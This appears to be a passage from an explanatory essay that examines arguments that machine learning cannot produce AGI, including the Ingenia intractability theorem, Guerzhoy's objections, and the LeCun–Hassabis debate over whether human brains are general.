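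As evidence that brains work this way, the review cites brain imaging in which coarse visual information guides recognition. This fits a process that runs from vague to crisp, but many other methods also work from coarse to fine. Perlovsky and Kozma are more cautious about the benefit, saying the process "presumably provides computational efficiency".

### Do networks need an explosive number of examples?

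In the review, Perlovsky says that even the neural networks of the time often needed a combinatorially large number of training examples. In the same year, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories, far more accurately than earlier programs. It learned from about 1.2 million photographs, although a colour image of the size it used, 224 by 224 pixels, can take more than 10³⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms. AlphaFold's training set was smaller still. Perlovsky's claim is false as a general claim about neural networks, but he was right that brains learn from far fewer examples than most networks need.

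A short calculation shows why a modest number of examples can be enough. Suppose a learner considers only 1,000-bit programs, of which there are about 10³⁰¹. A program that is wrong at least 10 percent of the time has a chance of at most 0.9⁷⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³²⁰, of getting 7,000 random examples right. Even among 10³⁰¹ programs, the chance that even one such program gets them all right is less than one in a billion billion. So if the learner finds a program that fits all 7,000 examples, it will almost certainly be right more than 90 percent of the time on new ones. The number of examples needed depends on the length of the program and the accuracy required, not on the number of possible inputs.

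But the calculation doesn't show how to find a program that fits, and nobody could test all 10³⁰¹ programs. If learning a mind involves a combinatorial explosion, it is more likely to be in this search than in the number of examples needed.

### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. They make the task as easy as they can. Ingenia has error-free data and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They also assume that human thinking is a form of computation, so at least one suitable program exists, the one that people's brains run.

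A situation is a string of up to n zeros and ones, and a behaviour is another such string. Ingenia can draw as many pairs of situations and behaviours as the method needs from a distribution D, which represents what people might do in different situations. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. The problem, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, such that

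Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

for situations s drawn from D. The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like. On the right, |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a random choice would be human-like, and ε(n) is a small margin. The method only has to find such a program with probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

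The standard is therefore extremely low. Suppose ten of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in any given situation, so a random choice is right 1 percent of the time. If n is 100 and both quantities are 1/n², the program has to be right only 1.01 percent of the time, and the method has to produce such a program in only one of every 10,000 attempts.

To show that even this is intractable, the paper uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives samples from a distribution of strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and a size limit k. They also receive a promise that one of two things is true:

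- **Perfect:** some efficient program of size k or less always gives the right label.
- **Chance:** no program of size k or less, however slow, does noticeably better than guessing.

They have to find out which. "Noticeably" here means by more than 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where n is the number of digits in each string and c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c is one half and the strings have 400 digits, that is about one in a million.

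The proof shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, set K equal to k, and run the learning method on the samples.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh samples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the program that does best.
4. Answer "perfect" if this program clearly beats guessing, and "chance" if it doesn't.

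If a perfect program exists, the learning method must sometimes produce one that beats guessing. With a success rate of 1 in 10,000, the probability that 100,000 attempts all fail is about 1 in 22,000. If the samples come from the "chance" case, no program within the size limit can beat guessing, so the method can't produce one. The answer is therefore almost always right.

Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that learning efficient programs is NP-hard, and van Rooij and colleagues rely on that work for the intractability of Perfect-vs-Chance. Hirahara's proof uses random choices to translate other problems into this one, so the conclusion requires a slightly stronger assumption than that P differs from NP. It requires that no fast method can solve every problem in NP, even if the method may make random choices and occasionally make a mistake. Most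 specialists believe this too, but nobody has proved it.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AGI is not inevitable, and that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human-like until someone tests it carefully. They apply this conclusion to language, reasoning, perception and other general abilities as well as to whole minds. They argue that dividing the work into parts wouldn't help, because anyone who could learn the parts and put them together quickly would have a fast method for learning the whole. They still think that cognition is computation, and they want researchers to use computational ideas to explain the mind without trying to build one.

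The size limit is important to the proof because even when no program of size k can beat guessing, a much longer one might. If the learning method could return that longer program, its success would no longer show which case applied. Engineers often train networks far larger than a task seems to require. Hirahara describes the proof's setting as lying between "proper" learning, where the learner must give its answer in a prescribed form, and "improper" learning, where it may use another form. Improper learning is closer to what engineers do.

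### Is human behaviour the hard case?

The main objection, made by Guerzhoy (2024) in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, is that the distribution D changes its meaning during the argument. D describes human behaviour in the statement of the problem, but in the proof the learning method has to work on whatever distribution appears in Perfect-vs-Chance. That distribution may have nothing to do with people, since the proof requires only that a computer can sample from it quickly. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail on such a distribution, and then it couldn't be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

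So the theorem shows that no fast method can learn from every distribution of this kind. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to calculate but hard to learn. Hirahara and Nanashima explain in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica* that the usual theoretical model requires a learner to succeed on every function in a class and every distribution of examples. But a builder of AGI needs to succeed on only one distribution.

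Guerzhoy supports the objection by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet in the proof. The proof doesn't rely on any facts about people, so it would also show that no method can learn to classify ImageNet photographs, although Krizhevsky and his colleagues achieved this in 2012. Someone could reply that the task is intractable and they were lucky, so Guerzhoy adds an example that luck can't explain. By the same reasoning, it would be intractable to learn to tell whether a picture is mostly dark or mostly light, which only requires averaging the brightness of its pixels and comparing the result with a threshold.

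The low standard in AI-by-Learning leads to a similar difficulty. If situations are messages and behaviours are written replies, the chance level is close to zero, because a random string of letters is almost never a human-like reply. A program that always answers "Could you say a bit more about that?" does much better than chance, because a person might well say this in a noticeable share of conversations. The program therefore meets the formal standard, although nobody would mistake it for a mind. If a program this simple can meet the standard for human conversation, the hardness in the theorem must come from other distributions.

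AlphaGo's first policy network correctly predicted more than half of the experts' moves in Go, which counts against the claim that learned systems cannot capture human behaviour "even approximately". Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that Go has a fixed board and fixed rules, whereas human abilities cover an unlimited range of situations. That distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't come from the theorem, because the proof contains no measure of generality that would make human conversation hard and Go easy.

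A defender might try to repair the proof by arguing that a person with a pen and enough paper can carry out any algorithm, including a code that nobody can break by looking at coded messages. If the data contain such messages, no quick learner could predict them. Guerzhoy replies that it is far from obvious that people carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. When they use paper, the data could include the intermediate steps, which may make learning much easier. If the key to a code is secret, neither the machine nor another person can predict the message. People who carry out a complicated procedure have usually received instructions for it, and a machine that has learned to follow instructions can do the same without working out the procedure from its results.

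The structure of human behaviour can also help a learner. Guerzhoy compares this to SAT, the general version of 3-SAT, which is NP-hard but becomes easy if every condition involves only two variables. Similarly, some networks learn quickly from photographs because they are built on the assumption that nearby pixels are related and that a cup is still a cup when it moves to the left. Such assumptions are called inductive biases, and nobody knows which, if any, would suit all human behaviour. Hirahara and Nanashima have used a form of compression to characterise the sequences that a computer can efficiently learn to predict, but nobody has shown whether human behaviour is among them. Guerzhoy claims to have shown only that van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved AGI infeasible, not that AGI is possible.

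Van Rooij and Guest were still defending the conclusion in 2026. Radboud University, where both work, quotes a comparison with tide tables, which people used to predict high and low water long before anyone could explain the tides. Their point is that an AI system that predicts what people do doesn't necessarily explain how they think. That is a good warning to psychologists, but it doesn't answer Guerzhoy's objection, because an AGI could have the human abilities it needs without explaining how people think. The comparison also fits badly with the theorem, because a tide table predicts the tides very well.

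### The test that brains set

Any limit that forbids minds in general must be false, because human minds exist. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, turns this into a dilemma for people who think that the mind is physical. Suppose that, if P differs from NP, no physical process could efficiently produce creatures with human-level language. The Earth did produce such creatures, so either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here, and perhaps an observation selection effect explains why we find ourselves where it happened. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P differs from NP than believe in such luck. It is easier still to reject the assumption that producing such creatures is intractable.

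Intractability describes how fast the work grows as a problem gets larger, which weakens the dilemma somewhat. A problem can be intractable in general while a single instance of moderate size takes a large but possible amount of work, and evolution had a whole planet and billions of years. A theorem about growth therefore doesn't by itself show that human minds are past the size at which the work becomes impossible. Complexity can still impose practical limits, since a problem that takes 2ⁿ steps is already hopeless when n is 200. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, overstates the case when it says that complexity theory sets no practical bounds on AI or human abilities because its results mainly describe fully general methods as problems grow without limit.

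However, evolution's search was too small to try every combination, so it must have built on partial successes, perhaps with some luck. Shulman and Bostrom's highest estimate for simulating the evolution of nervous systems is 10⁴⁴ operations a second for a year, a total of about 3 × 10⁵¹. If each operation had tested a complete program, that would have been enough to try every program of about 170 bits. The human genome contains roughly six billion bits, and even if only a thousandth of them matter for the brain, that is far too many to find that way. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* makes a similar point about proteins. Most would not fold reliably if their sequences were random, and the post describes evolution as having found "a tractable island inside an intractable ocean".

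Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution solved a different problem. It never had to imitate human behaviour, because whatever the surviving creatures did became human behaviour. They mention evolution only briefly in the main text of their paper, when they list "claims of evolvability" among the things that formal models can test.

Children are a closer parallel to Dr Ingenia. A child observes what people do in various situations, and within a few years behaves in a recognisably human way in situations she has never met. She also asks questions and gets corrected, but she has far less data than Ingenia, and much of it is unclear. The theorem is supposed to hold for any learning method, so it should hold for the one in a child's brain. Since children succeed, a learner with the right inductive bias must be able to learn human behaviour.

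A sceptic can then say that the hard part is finding that bias, which took evolution hundreds of millions of years. This is a serious point, and it may explain why machines need so much more data than children. But it replaces the claim of impossibility with a claim about how hard it is to find a good starting point, and the Ingenia theorem gives no estimate of that difficulty for human minds.

Van Rooij's earlier work suggests how to treat such a conflict. In 2008 she defended the tractable cognition thesis, which says that the computations people perform must be tractable because brains have limited time and neurons. This is compatible with the Ingenia theorem, since a program can be quick to run but very hard to find. The thesis also supports her advice to restrict any theory in which people solve intractable problems, and the same advice applies to learning. If a formal problem is intractable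 but children solve the real problem it is meant to describe, the formal problem is too general, and D should include only distributions that resemble human life.

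## Is the human brain itself general?

If brains avoid combinatorial explosion by handling only some kinds of problem, they may not be general, in which case they can't prove that general intelligence is possible. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner then at Meta, raised this objection in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly* reports that he told a podcast there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is "simply an illusion". Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", and that brains are "extremely general".

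*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, explains the two terms and denies that people have either kind of intelligence. Universal intelligence is the ability to act intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate. General intelligence, as Hassabis uses the term, is the ability to learn any computable task given enough time and resources.

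### LeCun's count

LeCun supports his view with a calculation about eyesight:

1. The optic nerve of one eye has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, the brain can receive 2^1,000,000 different patterns.
2. A visual task, such as deciding whether there is a cup in view, assigns a yes or a no to every pattern. The number of possible tasks is therefore 2^(2^1,000,000). With only two fibres, there would be four patterns and 16 tasks.
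3. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses. If 32 bits are enough to describe each one, 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits describe them all, so the brain can perform at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) of the tasks.

The number in the third step has about a million billion digits. That is tiny compared with the number of possible tasks, whose digits are so numerous that their count is itself a number with 301,030 digits. In AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, a clip from an earlier interview, LeCun concludes from a version of this argument that people are "ridiculously specialized". (He gives the number of tasks there as 2^1,000,000, which is really the number of patterns. The correct figure helps his case.)

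The arithmetic is right, but by the same standard, every possible computer would be specialised too. A computer made from all the atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10⁸⁰, with a thousand bits stored in each, could not perform all the yes-or-no tasks on 276 fibres, let alone a million. The brain already falls short at 52 fibres. Since nothing could meet this standard, we can't use it to explain how people differ from a chess program or a thermostat.

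Nearly all the tasks in the count are also useless. A typical one has no pattern, so describing it means listing the answer for each of the 2^1,000,000 inputs. Changing the input from a single fibre would change the answer about half the time. Recognising a cup is nothing like this, because a slightly different view of a cup still shows a cup.

The general form of this difficulty is the curse of dimensionality. In a panel discussion at CBMM, the MIT centre for research on brains, minds and machines, one speaker explained that a computation with more than a few inputs may need exponentially many parameters. Brain Inspired's *BI 229 Tomaso Poggio* describes a way to avoid this by building a complicated function out of many simple ones that each take only a few variables. For example, a million inputs could feed into 500,000 functions of two inputs each, whose outputs feed into 250,000 more,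 and so on until a single answer remains. This takes 999,999 functions, each with a table of four answers, so about four million answers describe the whole computation. A brain has ample room for that, provided the tasks it faces can be broken up in this way.

LeCun has a thought experiment that avoids some of these problems. Imagine a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and inserts a device that shuffles the fibres in a fixed way. The signals carry as much information as before, but points that are close together in the world now arrive far apart in the visual cortex, where most connections are short. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other children. He is probably right, and this would show that the brain's wiring depends on neighbouring points belonging together. But they do belong together in nearly everything people look at, so this dependence limits them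 very little.

He also suggests that people feel general only because they cannot imagine the tasks they are unable to grasp. His example is a container of gas, which we describe by its pressure, volume and temperature, treating the rest of what its molecules do as heat. Their movements may have some strong structure that we are "not wired to perceive". This is a better argument than the count, because it is about structured problems, which an intelligent being might want to solve. But it is very hard to assess, because people can discover things they can't perceive, as they did when they found radio waves with instruments, and nobody knows how much structure is beyond any instrument or theory people could devise.

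### The no-free-lunch theorem

Both sides also appeal to a result from the 1990s. David Wolpert proved that if every possible yes-or-no problem is equally likely, every learner averages 50 percent accuracy on unseen examples.

Suppose three on-off switches control a lamp, and a learner has seen what the lamp does in six of the eight possible settings. In all six, the lamp was on exactly when the first switch was, so the learner predicts the same for the other two. The lamp could behave in four ways across those two settings. If all four are equally likely, the learner gets both settings right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in the last. It therefore averages one right out of two, as would a learner that predicted the opposite.

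A related theorem says that for every learner there is some task on which it does badly and another learner does perfectly.

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that no system can be truly general. They also argue that if a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero. They cite Bylander's result that planning is intractable in the worst case, and point out that an agent can avoid the worst cases by restricting the environments and goals it deals with. Hassabis agrees that every finite system must specialise to some extent. In his conversation with Manyika, he says that no practical system can be optimised for every task at once, but that the brain could still learn almost anything.

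The theorem supports LeCun's side less than it seems to, because it assumes that a world without regularities is as likely as one with them. Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), call this assumption misguided. They argue that if the world tends to be structured, a learner that prefers the simplest theory consistent with its evidence can succeed in general. In the lamp example, most people would bet on the first switch, and with real lamps they would usually win.

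In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this more precise. They measure a dataset's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program can produce data with a pattern, but for random data there is usually no program shorter than one that lists everything. Fewer than one in 500 million random strings of zeros and ones can be shortened by 30 bits or more. Real data can usually be shortened by far more than that, so they are very different from a random draw from all possible data.

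The team also tested whether a learner designed for one field can be useful in another. They took tables of data from fields such as online advertising and airline delays, arranged the numbers like pixels in an image, and gave them to networks designed for vision. These networks are built on the assumption that nearby pixels are related, which is false of such tables. The networks still learned enough for the team to prove that their success would carry over to new examples. This is close to a test of LeCun's shuffled optic nerve, with a machine in place of a baby, and it suggests that a learner built on wrong assumptions about nearby values can still have other, more widely useful ones. Goldblum and colleagues found one such assumption in language models, which assign higher probability to simple sequences even before any training.

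None of this shows that a single learner is best at everything. Goldfeder and colleagues can still say that a specialist will beat a generalist at the specialist's own task, but the size of that advantage has to be measured. In the planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini, a general language model, solved more tasks than any of the three programs built for planning, and only slightly fewer than someone would solve by choosing the best of the three for each domain. Specialising therefore helped very little in these tests, though Gemini used far more computing power.

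### Is a brain a Turing machine?

Hassabis defends generality by arguing that brains and foundation models are approximate Turing machines, whose architecture could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. No brain has unlimited memory, but a pen and an endless supply of paper would make up for that.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that it isn't obvious that brains are approximately Turing machines, and that even if they are, people have too little time, memory and attention to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems. At one step a second, a person would need about 32 years to carry out a billion steps, which a computer can do in a second. For most programs, then, whether a person could run them in principle has little bearing on whether anyone ever will.

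Hassabis says that the brain can *learn* anything computable, but this doesn't follow from its ability to carry out any computation. A home computer from the 1980s could also run any program if someone kept adding memory, yet nobody thinks it was generally intelligent. It could follow instructions without being able to discover them. Some functions are easy to calculate but extremely hard to learn from examples. Hassabis therefore needs evidence of what people have actually learned, because a standard based only on computing is too easy to meet.

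### Chess

Both men use chess as evidence. LeCun said on the podcast that "we suck" at it because people don't have enough memory to explore a large tree of moves. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest player ever, isn't good at chess compared with the best computers, and that writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. In their view, he seems brilliant because other people are so much worse.

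Hassabis accepts that Carlsen doesn't play perfectly, but finds it amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

These two observations are compatible because LeCun's is about how well people perform at one task, and Hassabis's is about how many different things they can do. In a *Nature* comment discussed in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, four researchers use a pocket calculator as an example of something that is superhuman at arithmetic but lacks general intelligence. By the same reasoning, losing to a chess program doesn't make Carlsen less general.

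The invention of chess is not ideal evidence for Hassabis, however, because people naturally invent games that they can play, and they developed this one over centuries. Science is better evidence, because people did not choose how atoms or planets behave. Goldfeder and colleagues say that humans adapt extremely well "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address", but understanding quantum mechanics was not one of those tasks. Physicists very likely reuse abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as language and spatial reasoning, but if those abilities also extend to quantum mechanics, their range is much wider than the word "specialised" suggests.

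### Fast learning as a goal

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to give up AGI as a goal. They argue that a good definition must describe something feasible, be consistent, and let people measure progress, and that the popular definitions of AGI each fail at least one of these tests. Hassabis defines AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can, which they consider inconsistent because the human range of tasks isn't general. They call the goal of doing well in all computable environments infeasible. OpenAI's definition requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and they argue that it doesn't let people measure progress because the list of tasks to check would keep growing.

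Their replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills. They expect such systems to consist of specialised parts, and think people should use separate AIs for tasks as different as protein folding and laundry.

Measuring the speed of learning is a good idea because it distinguishes a system that has memorised many tasks from one that can cope with a new one. But the proposal has some of the faults it criticises in others. Someone has to choose which tasks the system should learn, and "any task humans can do" is as long a list as OpenAI's. The proposal keeps the range of other tasks finite by limiting them to "useful" ones, but it doesn't define "useful". It also allows a single system to pass each request to a specialised part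 of itself. Such a system could both predict protein structures and fold laundry, and most people would call it general.

Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that this is only about words. They answer that words matter when they define a field's goal, because people who believe humans are general may aim merely to imitate humans. The warning is fair, but it is compatible with everything Hassabis says about the brain.

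The two men do disagree about how to build such a system, though less than their exchange suggests. In Davos in January, both said that current language models were not at human level, and Hassabis called them "nowhere near" it (Fortune, 2026). By May, according to The Decoder, he thought AGI possible within five years. He expects foundation models to be its backbone. LeCun said in an interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* that making language models larger is "just not going to" produce human-level AI. He prefers networks that learn to predict how the world will change.

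One of his reasons is itself an argument from combinatorial explosion. If a model has a probability e of going wrong at each word, the chance that n words are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1 percent, a 1,000-word text would be entirely correct about once in 23,000 attempts. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. But models can check and correct their work, and the long mathematical proofs of 2026 would have been almost impossible if an early mistake had always ruined the rest.

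### What is left for the brain to prove?

Whether the brain is an existence proof depends on which definition of "general" one uses:

| Meaning of "general" | Does the brain qualify? | What its existence proves |
|---|---|---|
| As good as any specialist at every possible task | No, and nothing else could | Nothing |
| Able to carry out any computation, with unlimited time and memory | Roughly, but so does a home computer | Very little about intelligence |
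| Able to do what people can do, in all fields | Yes, by definition | That a physical system can have this range |
| Able to learn any human task better than people do, and useful tasks beyond those | No | That fast learning is possible up to the human level |

The third meaning is the usual one in arguments about AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues object that it is circular to define generality by what humans do and then present humans as the model of it. They are right that calling humans general is then uninformative. But the existence-proof argument requires only that a physical system does what people do, which remains true even if we call human abilities specialised.

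Even under the third meaning, the proof has a gap, because no single person can do everything that people can do. Hassabis wants a system to match the whole range of what the brain's architecture has achieved, including the work of the greatest scientists and artists. He suggests training an AI only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would also want it to invent a game as elegant as Go, whereas AlphaGo only found a new strategy for playing Go. Einstein's brain proves that a physical system can discover general relativity, and Beethoven's that one can write the Ninth Symphony. Neither proves that one system can do both, although nothing known about brains suggests that it would be impossible. A group of people can do both, and an AGI could be organised in the same way.
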